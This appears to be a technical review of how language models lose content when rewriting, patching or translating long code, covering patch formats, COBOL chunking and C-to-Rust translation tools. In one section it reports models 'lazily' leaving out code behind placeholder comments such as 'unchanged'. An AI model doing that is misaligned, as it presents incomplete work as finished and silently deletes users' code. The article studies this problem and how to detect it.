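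Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain in which most models reached that level, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached it in only 11 domains. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from the same group, reports an average loss for Python of less than 1%.

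More generally, models preserved repetitive and highly structured documents better than prose. Laban and colleagues connect this to training, since developers can automatically check answers in structured domains and reward the correct ones. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate* asked whether the Python result depends on how the benchmark scores Python and whether it extends to other general-purpose languages. The files were also short. The longest had about 400 lines, assuming 12 tokens a line, and the experiment on document size did not include Python. The Python result is encouraging for regenerating one module at a time, but it provides little evidence about regenerating a program of 50,000 lines.

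Scores also varied with the type of edit, although the correlations were weak. GPT 5.2 did worse on tasks that required splitting and merging files or sorting items into categories, and better on local changes to text. Its average score fell from 94.0% on tasks with a single type of operation to 82.6% on tasks that combined five. A port that also reorganises a program into new modules is more like the harder tasks.

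### The dispute over tools

In the main experiment, models had to write out every document in full. Laban and colleagues also ran four GPT models as agents that could read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse as agents, by about 6 points on average after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% as an agent, compared with 71.5% in the main experiment. The agents did worse even though they had the advantage of being able to leave distractors unopened, and read only about a fifth of them.

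Simon Willison argued on Hacker News that reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding agents have tools that replace one passage without changing the rest of the file, but the experiment's harness, the software around the model, had none. Willison acknowledged that a capable model could use Python to make such replacements, and found that the prompt left the choice of method to the model.

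The paper's appendix supports much of this objection. It lists no search-and-replace tool. GPT 4.1 edited by writing files directly in 75% of cases and by running code in 10%. GPT 5.4 wrote files directly in 49% of cases, so about half of its edits were still regeneration. It ran code in 45% and mixed the two methods in the remaining 6%. The edits that used code might have been patches, or scripts that contained the whole new document as text. The logs record which tools a model called but not the code it ran, so they can't show which.

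However, a search-and-replace tool would not have helped with every task, because Laban and colleagues chose edits that transform much of the document, such as converting every amount in a ledger to euros. A patch for such an edit would leave few lines untouched. A script could still move or convert the entries without retyping them if the model could express the edit as a rule, but the benchmark avoids tasks that a short program could complete by itself. The experiment shows that access to generic tools doesn't stop the losses, but not how well a purpose-built editing agent would do. Microsoft itself cautions against treating the harness as representative of production systems.

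Later work shows that the harness can greatly affect how often a model changes things by mistake. In *EditPPT* (2026), a system for editing slides, a dispatcher passes work to five specialist agents. Replacing these with a single agent that had all 37 tools and used the same model, gpt-6-luna, raised the number of slides altered by mistake from 9 to 98. Most of the errors came from requests that applied only to slides meeting some condition. Switching off the check after each edit had a smaller effect, lowering task success by 3.3 points.

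Nobody appears to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 on newer models. OpenAI models' scores on it rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4 in 16 months, so current models would probably do considerably better than those in the table. They still lose content, though. *AVCodeEdit* (November 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents edit audio and video, gave GPT-6.1 Sol and two other recent models three successive editing goals in the same code project. By the third round, 88% to 92% of the source-preservation checks that had passed at first still passed.

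### Patches against full rewrites

A patch protects untouched lines because the model never writes them. With Anthropic's text editor tool, for example, the model supplies the old text and its replacement, and ordinary software makes the substitution. Suppose, for illustration, that a model miscopies one line in 100,000. It has a 53% chance of making at least one copying error if it rewrites a 76,000-line proof to change ten lines, compared with about 0.01% if it writes only those ten lines.

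The drawback is that the software has to find the right place to edit. *datasette-agent-edit 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) notes that the replacement command in Claude's editor fails if the old text is not unique. In the guesthouse program, a patch whose old text is only `return (` matches a line in `book` and another in `cost`, so the editor rejects it. A patch that gives `return (end-start)*rate`, without the spaces in the original, matches nothing if the editor requires an exact match. These failures are relatively harmless because the file is unchanged and the model can try again. Edits located by line number are riskier. If an earlier edit has shifted the file by two lines, the new text can go into the wrong place without any error message.

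Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, compared the formats by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write its edits in each one. These are its average scores on five sets of code-editing tasks:

| What the model writes | Tasks solved |
| --- | ---: |
| Changed lines, located by line number | 14.1% |
| The same, with three lines of context | 33.2% |
| Changed lines, located by surrounding text | 54.4% |
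| Whole functions containing a change | 57.3% |
| The whole program | 57.1% |

The line-number formats did badly because models are poor at producing exact positions, and the patching software in this test applied edits at the given line numbers without checking the surrounding text. Locating edits by their text instead of by line number removed most of the gap. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rest to the use of fragments, since models have learned mostly from complete, well-formed code. Replacing whole functions did about as well as rewriting the program, also with two other small models.

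Rankings of patch formats vary. In *Diff-XYZ* (2025), search-and-replace edits consistently outperformed unified diffs, a standard format that marks added and removed lines. In earlier tests for the coding tool Aider, GPT-4 did better with unified diffs. All these comparisons mainly measure whether the model can produce a correct edit. They are weaker evidence about what happens to the parts of a long file that should stay unchanged, where a patch should have its greatest advantage.

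Patches also save fewer tokens as more of the file changes. A search-and-replace edit contains both the old and the new text, so changing half the lines in a file takes about as many tokens as rewriting all of it. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained models to choose whichever format was shorter. Combined with block-level or function-level edits, this approach matched the accuracy of full rewrites and reduced cost and waiting time by more than 30% on long code. Translation to another language changes nearly every line, so the first draft has to be a full rewrite of each piece, and patches are useful only for later repairs.

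The more serious weakness is that a patch can apply correctly but miss other passages that also need to change. In the first section, a patch to `cost` changed the meaning of the end day there but not in `clash`. *LEDGER* (2026), a document-editing system that retrieves related passages through a dependency graph, includes test cases for this kind of dependency. In one, the model adds a definition in section 2, an example that uses it in section 3 and a reference to both in section 5. Anyone who later patches the definition must also check the other two sections, but the editor will accept the patch even if they don't. In a full rewrite, the model at least has to go through every affected line, although it may copy outdated ones unchanged.

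### Omissions and placeholders

Models sometimes shorten a long rewrite by leaving out code and putting a comment in its place. Cheng and colleagues call this lazy coding and describe it as a habit of current models. A person reading the reply in a chat can fill the gap from the old version, but software that saves the reply over the original file will delete the missing code. The guesthouse's `clash` function might come back like this:

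```python
def clash(a, b):
    # dormitory rule unchanged
    return a[0] == b[0] and a[1] < b[2] and b[1] < a[2]
```

The dormitory rule is lost here just as in the first section's rewrite. Python ignores the comment, whereas Lean would warn about a `sorry`.

The output format can influence how often this happens. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* reports on a benchmark that used large files to provoke such omissions. An older version of GPT-4 scored 26% with search-and-replace edits and 59% with unified diffs. It could score at most 72%, because 28% of the files did not fit in its 8,000-token window. Aider's explanation is that a diff resembles data for a strict program more than a message to a person, which discourages informal instructions such as "the rest stays the same". Both formats were patches, so patching alone does not prevent placeholders. A placeholder in the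 replacement text also deletes code, but only within the passage the patch replaces.

Searching the output for comments like "unchanged" or "rest of code" will find many placeholders, and comparing lists of functions will find whole functions that are missing. Neither check would find the missing dormitory rule if the model had dropped it without leaving a comment. In DELEGATE-52, missing or cut-off content made up 35% of the failures Laban and colleagues classified, and 28% even for Claude 4.6 Opus.

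## Where to cut: translating long COBOL programs to Java

Patches can't produce the first draft of a translation, so someone has to decide where to cut a program that is too long for one pass. This decision is unusually hard for COBOL, a business language from the late 1950s that banks, insurers and governments still run on mainframes. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 200 billion lines in use.

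Rule-based software can already translate COBOL programs of any length. GnuCOBOL, a free compiler that converts COBOL to C as an intermediate step, passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in a standard suite, but people can barely read the C it produces. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program that a person can write in about 20 lines of C, for which GnuCOBOL produced 283 lines and two header files. Language models write more readable code but make more mistakes.

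### Why COBOL resists division

A COBOL program has four divisions in a fixed order, as *COBOLAssist* (2026) explains. The most important here are the last two, the data division, which declares the variables, and the procedure division, which contains the instructions, grouped into named paragraphs. This invented example calculates a guesthouse bill, with dormitory beds at half price, and leaves out the lines that read in the booking.

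```text
   DATA DIVISION.
   WORKING-STORAGE SECTION.
   01 BOOKING.
      05 ROOM-TYPE   PIC X(9).
      05 START-DAY   PIC 9(3).
      05 END-DAY     PIC 9(3).
   01 NIGHTS         PIC 9(3).
   01 ROOM-RATE      PIC 9(3).
   01 BILL           PIC 9(5).

   PROCEDURE DIVISION.
 1 MAIN-PARA.
 2     PERFORM COUNT-NIGHTS THRU SET-BILL
 3     DISPLAY BILL
 4     STOP RUN.
 5 COUNT-NIGHTS.
 6     COMPUTE NIGHTS = END-DAY - START-DAY.
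 7 SET-BILL.
 8     COMPUTE BILL = NIGHTS * ROOM-RATE
 9     IF ROOM-TYPE = "DORMITORY"
10         COMPUTE BILL = BILL / 2
11     END-IF.
```

The paragraphs take no parameters. `COUNT-NIGHTS` stores its result in the shared variable `NIGHTS`, which `SET-BILL` then reads. *Identifying procedural structure in cobol programs* describes this use of global variables as normal COBOL practice. A model given only `SET-BILL` cannot determine where `NIGHTS` gets its value or how many digits it holds. The declarations may be in separate shared files, called copybooks, that the program imports.

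Control flow also crosses paragraph boundaries. Line 2 runs everything from the start of `COUNT-NIGHTS` to the end of `SET-BILL`, then returns to line 3. If another line contained only `PERFORM COUNT-NIGHTS`, control would return once line 6 had run. The point of return depends on the calling statement, as IBM's *Basic PERFORM statement* explains, so you can't tell from `COUNT-NIGHTS` alone what happens when it ends. Without a `PERFORM`, control falls through from one paragraph to the next, and a `GO TO` can send it elsewhere. *Cobol Minefield Detection* (2006) links both features to error-prone code.

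Some behaviour depends on compiler conventions that don't appear in the program. In an example from Entin and colleagues, a program asks for two strings and prints "foo" if they are equal. It also prints "foo" when the user enters nothing, because GnuCOBOL gives the variables starting values automatically. A translator has to know this convention to reproduce the behaviour.

### The fewest chunks that keep units whole

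The easiest way to divide a program is to cut it every so many lines. *Can LLMs Replace Humans During Code Chunking?* (2025), a study of old government software, warns that this can separate essential parts of a routine. With a limit of nine lines, the first chunk of the guesthouse program ends at line 9, and the second contains only this:

```text
10         COMPUTE BILL = BILL / 2
11     END-IF.
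```

The condition is in the other chunk. A model that translates these two lines alone may halve every guest's bill.

Chakaravarthy, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Translation of Long Code Blocks using Large Language Models*, propose hierarchical chunking, which aims to divide a program into as few chunks as possible while keeping each one semantically coherent and within a set number of lines. Fewer chunks generally means fewer places where a shared variable or a jump crosses a cut. They divide the program with a greedy heuristic, which makes the best immediate choice at each step. They also compute a lower bound on the number of chunks with dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. No permitted division has fewer chunks than this bound, so the difference between the bound and the heuristic's count is the most chunks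 that a better division could save.

A simplified version, made up for illustration and not their published algorithm, shows how the two fit together. The program is a tree in which the procedure division contains paragraphs, paragraphs contain statements, and statements may contain other statements. A chunk is a run of neighbouring units with the same parent, up to L lines in total. The greedy method goes through the units in order:

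1. If the next unit fits in the current chunk, add it.
2. If it doesn't fit there but has at most L lines, start a new chunk with it.
3. If it has more than L lines, close the current chunk and apply the same steps to the unit's parts. Then start a new chunk for whatever follows.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same descent into the parts of an oversized unit in systems that search code.

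The three guesthouse paragraphs have four, two and five lines. With L = 9, the first two share a chunk and `SET-BILL` gets its own. This produces two chunks, the same number as the fixed cut, but keeps the `IF` statement whole.

With L = 4, `SET-BILL` is too long to fit in a single chunk. Its heading (one line) and first calculation (one line) form one chunk, and its `IF` statement (three lines) forms another. `MAIN-PARA` and `COUNT-NIGHTS` have a chunk each, so the total is four.

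Eleven lines could in principle fit into three chunks of up to four lines. To find the true minimum, let F(i) be the fewest chunks that cover the first i parts of a unit, with F(0) = 0. If part i has at most L lines, then

F(i) = 1 + the smallest F(j),

where j ranges over the earlier positions for which parts j+1 to i fit in one chunk. If part i is longer than L, then F(i) is F(i−1) plus the minimum for part i itself. For `SET-BILL` this gives 1, 1 and 2. For the whole program it gives 1, 2 and 4, so the greedy answer is the best possible. Three chunks would require putting `COUNT-NIGHTS` together with the first two lines of `SET-BILL`, which splits a paragraph merely to fill the space. The fewest possible chunks therefore depends on which units the method must keep whole.

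In this simplified version, the greedy method always produces the fewest chunks. It may not if a chunk can combine paragraphs that are not neighbours. With paragraphs of 60, 60, 40 and 40 lines and a limit of 100, going through them in order produces three chunks, while pairing each long paragraph with a short one produces two. The drawback in COBOL is that such pairings can put neighbouring paragraphs in different chunks even though control may fall through from one to the next.

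Chakaravarthy and colleagues report that chunking produced significantly better translations of real COBOL applications than baselines without it. This is evidence for dividing long programs, but the gain might come from shorter inputs rather than the choice of boundaries, since models become less reliable as inputs grow. To isolate the effect of the boundaries, researchers would need to compare these chunks with fixed-size chunks of similar length.

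### Boundary tests from code search

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for a different task, in which a model writes new code for an existing project. The system divides the project into chunks, searches for those that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. The results of two studies from 2026 appear to conflict on whether the chunks should follow the structure of the code.

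Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, found that splitting code by structure worked much better than splitting it by length. They compared an index that stores each function, class and module-level variable whole with one that stores fixed chunks of 2,048 tokens, each overlapping the next by half, using the same search method and model for both. The model had to write a whole Python function, which they checked with unit tests. Storing whole units raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate from 8.46% to 16.67% on the DevEval benchmark and from 14.03% to 20.79% on RepoExec.

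In one failure with fixed chunks, the search found the parts of a file-handling class that define `isdir` and `listdir` but missed the part that defines `exists`. The model then called `isfile`, which the class doesn't have.

Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, reached a different result across 864 combinations of chunking method, search method, model and settings. Their models completed a piece of code at the cursor, in at most 50 tokens, and scored only if the text matched the original exactly, apart from spacing. These are the averages on their main benchmark, RepoEval:

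| Chunks | Calls to code in other files | Ordinary lines |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| No retrieved code | 34.13% | 43.80% |
| Whole functions | 42.27% | 51.27% |
| Declarations without function bodies | 45.85% | 54.84% |
| Syntax-tree chunks (cAST) | 45.93% | 56.54% |
| Overlapping windows of fixed size | 46.23% | 56.91% |

Splitting code into whole functions scored lowest with every search method and every model. The syntax-tree method, which splits large units and merges small neighbours much as in the COBOL example, did about as well as fixed windows. In a smaller test on Java, the syntax-tree method scored highest, with 27.62% against 26.51% for windows and 22.31% for functions.

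Wu and colleagues give two reasons why whole functions did poorly as chunks. First, functions are often short, so the ten retrieved chunks could leave part of the space for retrieved code unused. This can't be the only cause, because the gap remained at smaller limits that the functions did fill. Second, function chunks omit code outside functions, such as module-level variables. Le-Anh and colleagues keep those variables in their index, so the structural chunks that did best in their study differ from Wu's function chunks. Le-Anh's fixed chunks were also larger than most of Wu's windows, which held 1,000 to 3,000 characters, not counting spaces.

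The scoring also differs. Matching a few dozen tokens exactly may depend mostly on seeing similar code nearby, while a whole function has to call the right parts of the project to pass its tests. Neither result shows how much boundaries matter to today's largest models, because Wu and colleagues used models with 6 to 9 billion parameters and the indexing comparison by Le-Anh and colleagues used models with 1.5 and 7 billion.

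Both studies test retrieval for writing new code, which differs from translation in two ways. Retrieval can leave out most of a project, but a translation has to cover every line, including the code between functions. Retrieval also depends on guesses about what the unwritten code will need. In Le-Anh and colleagues' RepoExec test, a keyword search found 65% of the functions that the new code depended on but only 32% of the variables. Translation doesn't require guessing, because `SET-BILL` already names `NIGHTS` and a program can look up the declaration of `NIGHTS`.

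### Shared decisions for separate paragraphs

IBM's commercial translator, watsonx Code Assistant for Z, splits a COBOL program at paragraph boundaries, but only after designing the Java classes for the whole program. As Froimovich and colleagues describe it, a component called Class Designer analyses the program and proposes the classes, which a developer can revise. The tool then creates the class files with empty methods, and a language model fills in one method at a time from the corresponding COBOL paragraph.

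The model receives three maps along with the COBOL paragraph. One gives the Java equivalent of each COBOL variable, another shows how to call the methods that replace other paragraphs, and the third gives the new method's signature and the local variables it must declare. For the guesthouse program, the variable map could place `NIGHTS` in a `Bill` class, so both methods would use the same field. The model can still depart from the map. In the paper's example, which IBM edited to illustrate its quality checks, the map gives `dfhcommarea.getCaCustomerNum()` for reading the customer number, but the Java code uses `caCustomerNum`.

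IBM evaluates the paragraphs separately because errors accumulate. If a program has ten paragraphs and each is 90% likely to be right, the whole program has only a 35% chance of being right. But a paragraph can match its maps and still be wrong if the class design is wrong, so this method also needs a global check.

*Enterprise scale COBOL to Java translation*, another IBM paper on the tool, reports median scores above 80% for structure and 75% for function on 20 demonstration programs and 10 customer applications. A language model assigned these scores, so they don't measure how many programs ran correctly. Froimovich and colleagues caution that language models used as judges often know too little about IBM's mainframe software.

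### Regeneration through a written specification

Line-by-line translation can produce "JOBOL", which is COBOL written in Java syntax. Grynets, Piznak and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, try to avoid this by having a model write the new code from a plain-language specification of the old program. Software first extracts facts from the source, such as names, conditions and the data the program reads or writes. A model uses the code and these facts to write the specification, without terms specific to the old language. A further step compares the specification with the source and corrects only the faulty passages, because a full rewrite could add new errors.

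The description lets a person review the model's understanding before any new code exists, but it also makes omissions more serious. If the description leaves out the dormitory discount, the new program can match it and still charge dormitory guests full price.

In Grynets and colleagues' experiments, badly chosen chunks made the output more likely to miss parts of the source. They also led to invented behaviour, invalid code and more manual correction. The paper gives no figures for these effects. It recommends chunks that form a meaningful unit, overlap little, depend on little outside themselves and can be parsed on their own. The last property is easy to test with a parser, which would immediately reject the guesthouse chunk that has an `END-IF` but no `IF`.

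To measure omissions, Grynets and colleagues propose dividing the number of source facts in the description by the number in the source. They also propose comparing the dependencies of the old and new programs:

α = 1 − (dependencies lost / dependencies in the source).

This second measure can miss the loss of the dormitory discount. If the dependencies are calls between paragraphs, deleting the `IF` statement breaks none of them, so α stays at 1.

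A related test covered rewriting technical documentation as business documentation, and 22 of 24 chunks passed. Of the two that failed, one distorted the rules for updating an inventory and the other left out an important report. The business documents mentioned only about half of the technical entities (a recall of 0.52), which Grynets and colleagues consider appropriate for a summary. But regenerating code requires the details that such a summary omits, so their design gets them from the original technical documentation.

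Their code dataset included Java, Python, C and several SQL dialects but no COBOL, and they warn that the results may not carry over to old mainframe systems. Two COBOL projects cover the first half of the route, from code to text. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) reports that analysis became about 3.2 to 3.3 times faster on 3.4 million lines. That speedup doesn't show that the extracted requirements are complete enough to rebuild the software. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) splits files that exceed the model's input limit into functions, explains each one and merges the explanations step by step, giving the model a record of which functions depend on which. Each merge can lose small exceptions, much as compaction does.

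## Translating C to Rust one function at a time

Separately translated C functions can handle a shared variable inconsistently, as COBOL paragraphs can, but they can also be inconsistent about which function frees memory. A C program must release memory obtained with `malloc` exactly once, by calling `free`. If no function frees it, the program leaks memory, and if two functions do, the program may crash or become vulnerable to attack. C's types don't show which function should free the memory.

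Rust is a newer language for the same kind of low-level software as C. Its types encode rules for using memory safely, and its compiler rejects code that breaks them. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) attribute up to 70% of high-severity security flaws to memory errors. They work at Intel on a programme that aims to automate the translation of C into safe Rust, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

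### What the Rust compiler requires

In Rust, each value has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner reaches the end of its scope, such as the end of a function, Rust frees the value. A function can pass ownership to another function, after which it can no longer use the value. It can also lend the value and remain the owner, which is called borrowing. Any number of borrowers may read a value at once, but a borrower that can change it must be the only one. The compiler also checks lifetimes to ensure that no borrower can use a value after it has been freed.

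C uses the type `char *` whether a parameter points to one character or a long text, and whether the function reads, changes or frees it. To choose the Rust type, a translator has to follow each piece of memory through every function that handles it. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes this as reconstructing how resources flow through pointers, aliases (several pointers to the same memory) and calling conventions. The type `void *` is even harder to translate because it doesn't specify what kind of data the pointer points to. The caller and the called function have to agree on that by convention.

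A rule-based translator can avoid most of this work. C2Rust keeps C's raw pointers and marks the code `unsafe`, a Rust keyword that permits operations whose safety the compiler can't check. The result usually compiles and behaves like the original, but gains little of Rust's protection. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Rustine, a tool that uses language models, and compares it with C2Rust. For a C program of 13,200 lines, C2Rust's output had 35,228 unsafe lines and Rustine's had 34.

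### Two functions that free the same label

This invented C code prints a door label for the guesthouse. The function `strdup` copies the text into newly allocated memory.

```c
void print_label(char *label) {
    puts(label);
}

void check_in(void) {
    char *label = strdup("Room 4");
    print_label(label);
    free(label);
}
```

Here `check_in` frees the label, and `print_label` only reads it. Suppose that a model translates each function in a separate session and keeps the raw pointers:

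```rust
unsafe fn print_label(label: *mut c_char) {
    let text = CString::from_raw(label);
    println!("{}", text.to_str().unwrap());
}

unsafe fn check_in() {
    let label = CString::new("Room 4").unwrap().into_raw();
    print_label(label);
    drop(CString::from_raw(label));
}
```

The call to `from_raw` in `print_label` makes `text` the owner of the label, so Rust frees the memory when the function ends. A test that gives `print_label` a label and checks the output for "Room 4" will succeed. The test of `check_in` also succeeds, because it uses the original `print_label`, which doesn't free the label. But when the two translations run together, both free the label.

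The opposite mistake is harder to find. If `print_label` doesn't free the label's memory and `check_in` relies on it to do so, the memory is never freed. The assembled program still prints the right text, so even a check of the whole program's output will pass. Finding the leak requires a tool that monitors memory.

With safe Rust types, the compiler would catch the double free before any test runs. If `print_label` takes a `String`, it becomes the owner of the label, and the compiler rejects a `check_in` that uses the label afterwards. If `print_label` takes a `&str`, it only borrows the text, and `check_in` frees the text when it returns. Either choice works if both functions follow it, and the compiler checks that they do.

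This protection depends on an accurate function signature (the function's name, parameters and return type). *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) describes a case where the tool C2SaferRust replaced a direct use of a raw pointer with a tidier call that was still unsafe, but removed the word `unsafe` from the function's signature. Programmers calling the function could no longer tell from its signature that the risk remained.

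### Interfaces before function bodies

One remedy is to choose the types that functions share before translating their bodies. *&inator* (2026) calls this interface translation and argues that, once the interfaces are correct, a translator can work on one body at a time and be confident that the pieces will fit together. This step is difficult enough that CRUST-Bench, a benchmark of 100 C projects, supplies interfaces that people translated by hand. A fixed list of interfaces also helps prevent omissions. *ORBIT* (2026) maps every C function to an empty Rust counterpart because its translating agent might otherwise miss some.

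Oxidizer, the Go-to-Rust tool by Zhang and colleagues from the first section, settles the interfaces in a separate phase. Go frees memory automatically, so the source raises no question about who calls `free`, but the tool still has to find Rust types that suit the whole project. For each piece, in dependency order, it does the following:

1. It gives the model the Go code and a summary of the Rust code that the piece relies on. The summary has types, global variables and function signatures, but no function bodies. Functions that call each other go to the model together.
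2. It adds translation rules for Go features with no direct Rust equivalent. For example, Go can compute a global variable's starting value when the program starts, but Rust needs the value at compile time. The rule tells the model to use a wrapper that computes the value on first use, and ordinary software confirms that the wrapper is there.
3. It compiles the piece with everything translated so far and returns any errors to the model.
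4. It runs the conversion check described in the first section, on function signatures as well as data types. In the paper's running example, this exposes a function whose two parameters the model had swapped.

If a function still doesn't compile after 15 attempts but its signature is sound, Oxidizer gives it a body that calls the original Go function, so the rest of the translation can continue.

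### Comparing each function with its recorded behaviour

In the next phase, Oxidizer freezes the signatures and tests the bodies. For every logged input i, the translated function must satisfy

translated function(i in Rust form) = logged output in Rust form.

If the original returned an error, the translation must return one too. The logged output includes any changes the function made to its inputs. Each test uses the original Go code for the functions that the tested one calls, so a failure must come from the tested function itself. But the tests never run the translated functions together, so they missed the double free in the label example.

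These are the results for the eight projects, all with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

| Project | Lines | Functions | Compiled | Matched the original |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| geo | 9,766 | 780 | 94% | 68% |
| ach | 6,642 | 369 | 96% | 65% |
| stats | 1,241 | 79 | 100% | 73% |
| textrank | 1,132 | 69 | 97% | 75% |
| go-edlib | 639 | 25 | 100% | 81% |
| checkdigit | 428 | 29 | 100% | 86% |
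| gonameparts | 413 | 15 | 100% | 71% |
| histogram | 314 | 23 | 100% | 63% |

The original tests never ran some of the remaining functions, which Oxidizer counts as failures, and some others have random output. Others were plainly wrong because they called the wrong function or used an incorrect operator. The translation of geo was incomplete, as 43 functions totalling 1,236 lines were still calls to the original Go code.

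Most of the benefit came from the translation rules and the type checks. Without the conversion check, the average share of matching functions fell from 73% to 62%. With the translation rules removed as well, Oxidizer could not finish translating any of the eight projects. Repairing function bodies after a failed comparison produced only 20 more matching functions in total. Zhang and colleagues suggest that little was left to fix by then.

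They expect the approach to extend to C, but only with more analysis of the source. For instance, a C pointer's type doesn't show whether it points to one value or an array, and Rust uses different types for the two.

### Rewriting the C code first

Dehghan and colleagues make the C code easier to translate before a model sees it. Rustine first expands macros, which are abbreviations that C replaces with other code before compiling. It then rewrites pointer arithmetic, in which a program steps through memory by changing an address. This invented fragment adds up a list of prices:

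```c
total += *price++;      /* original: read a price, move the pointer on */

total += price[n];      /* rewritten: read price number n */
n += 1;
```

Safe Rust has no equivalent of the first form but handles the second easily and checks that n is within the list. When the researchers retranslated the affected code without this rewriting, pointer arithmetic in the Rust output rose by 83% and unsafe lines by 64%.

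Rustine also adds `const` to parameters that a function never changes, which indicates to the model that it can use a read-only borrow. If a function takes up more than half the context window, Rustine moves parts of it into helper functions. After refactoring, it runs the project's tests and undoes the changes if the tests fail.

Rustine then builds a dependency graph of functions, data types and global variables, and creates a Rust project in which every function has a placeholder body. DeepSeek-V3 fills in these bodies from the bottom of the graph upwards. Each prompt contains the function's C code, the signatures of the translated functions it calls, the data types and global variables it uses, and documentation for C library functions. If the code still doesn't compile after eight further prompts, Rustine switches to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and adds a worked example of a similar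 compiler error.

Finally, Rustine runs the translated test suite on the assembled Rust program, whereas Oxidizer compares functions in isolation. When tests fail, Rustine takes the failures one at a time and prompts a model to repair the functions most likely to be responsible.

All 23 programs in the benchmark compiled. They ranged from 27 to 13,200 lines, and an average translation took 3.9 hours and cost $0.48.

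### What passing 87% of assertions leaves untested

After human repair, the translations passed 1,063,099 of 1,221,192 assertions (87%), which are lines in a test that require a particular result. An experienced developer worked on 13 of the programs for up to ten hours each and brought 11 to a perfect score, taking 4.5 hours on average. Dehghan and colleagues count the other ten as fully equivalent without human help, but they list no assertions for two of them, so compiling is the only reported check on those two.

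The total also weights programs very unequally. Two programs, genann and lodepng, contain 98.7% of the assertions. Although genann has only nine tests, it has 521,556 assertions, presumably because most of them run inside loops. All but 258 of the failures come from lodepng, which passed 77% of its assertions. If the 21 programs with assertions counted equally, the average would be 98.6%. Neither average measures how much the tool achieved alone.

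Coverage is the larger limitation. On average, the tests ran 74.7% of functions and 72.2% of lines, even after the researchers added more tests. For the compression program bzip2, they ran only 10% of functions and 6% of lines. Its translation passed all 36 assertions, but that is very little evidence that the untested code is correct. Assertions about output would also miss memory leaks.

C2Rust, by contrast, passed every assertion for lodepng. Its translation was faithful but had 13,030 unsafe lines, compared with 117 for Rustine's.

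Some of Rustine's bugs came from how functions interacted. In the game robotfindskitten, the translated `process_input` locked a global variable, then called functions that needed the same lock, so the program would have waited forever. The developer fixed this by releasing the lock before the calls. A test like Oxidizer's could miss the bug, because the original versions of the called functions would not try to acquire the Rust lock.

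### Missing context and surplus context

A model that translates one function at a time needs information about other functions, and too little or too much of it can cause errors. *RustRepoTrans* (Ou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 375 functions from projects that developers had rewritten in Rust from C, Java or Python. The model receives the original function, its new Rust signature and all its dependencies in the Rust project, 5.4 on average. It must then write a body that passes the project's tests.

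Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 43.5% of these tasks, compared with 74.3% of a sample of self-contained programs from an older benchmark. Models struggled to fit code into an existing project even though the prompts included the dependencies. The gap of about 31 points therefore doesn't measure the effect of missing context, and the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Errors related to dependencies, such as calls to functions that don't exist, made up 67.6% of failures across the seven models.

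A separate experiment withheld context. DeepSeek-R1, the best model tested, solved 51.5% of tasks when given all dependencies. Its average across five conditions, ranging from all dependencies to none, was 35.8%, so it averaged about 32% in the four conditions where some or all were missing. Adding similar but irrelevant functions and types lowered scores less, with DeepSeek-R1 keeping 92.7% of its original score and DeepSeek-V3 keeping 86.2%.

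That version of DeepSeek-R1 dates from May 2025. With one chance to correct its errors, it reached 62.1%. Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models on this benchmark.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, compared ways of choosing the context. Their system, DepTrans, finds what each C function depends on, searches the Rust project for the closest equivalents and includes only those, with large data structures reduced to short descriptions. On 145 functions from two projects, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B produced these results:

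| Context | Compiled | Correct |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| The C function alone | 14.5% | 4.8% |
| The complete C and Rust files | 37.9% | 26.2% |
| Selected dependencies, no repair | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| Selected dependencies, with repair | 57.2% | 41.4% |

About half of the 15-point gain over complete files seems to come from repair and half from better context. After extra training, a smaller 7-billion-parameter model translated 43.5% of the functions correctly.

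Whole projects were much harder. With the trained model, Feng and colleagues got 27 of the 100 projects in CRUST-Bench to compile, and 5 passed all their tests. They also got 7 of 15 internal Huawei projects to compile, but those had no Rust tests to check behaviour.

### Callers as evidence of what a function should do

Translating from the bottom of the dependency graph upwards gives the model the functions that a piece calls, but not the functions that call it. When the model translates `print_label`, it therefore can't tell which function frees the label, because only the caller shows this.

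Intel's tool, IDEAS, therefore adds examples of C code that uses the piece. There may be hundreds, so Arvinte and Cornelius rank them to choose which to include in the limited context. For each calling function, the tool counts six features, in order of priority: `void` pointers, pointers to functions, unions (memory that can hold different types at different times), ordinary pointers, arrays and data fields. It compares functions by the first count and uses the next only to break a tie, so a function with one `void` pointer ranks above a function with fifty ordinary pointers and no harder features.

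In one example, a data structure has a `void *` field called `hash_table`, whose real type appears only in a function that uses the field. When the prompt included that function, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the specific Rust type in all ten attempts. The ranking may work less well for ownership, because none of the six counts covers calls to `free`. A simple caller such as `check_in` could lose its place to functions with more complicated pointers.

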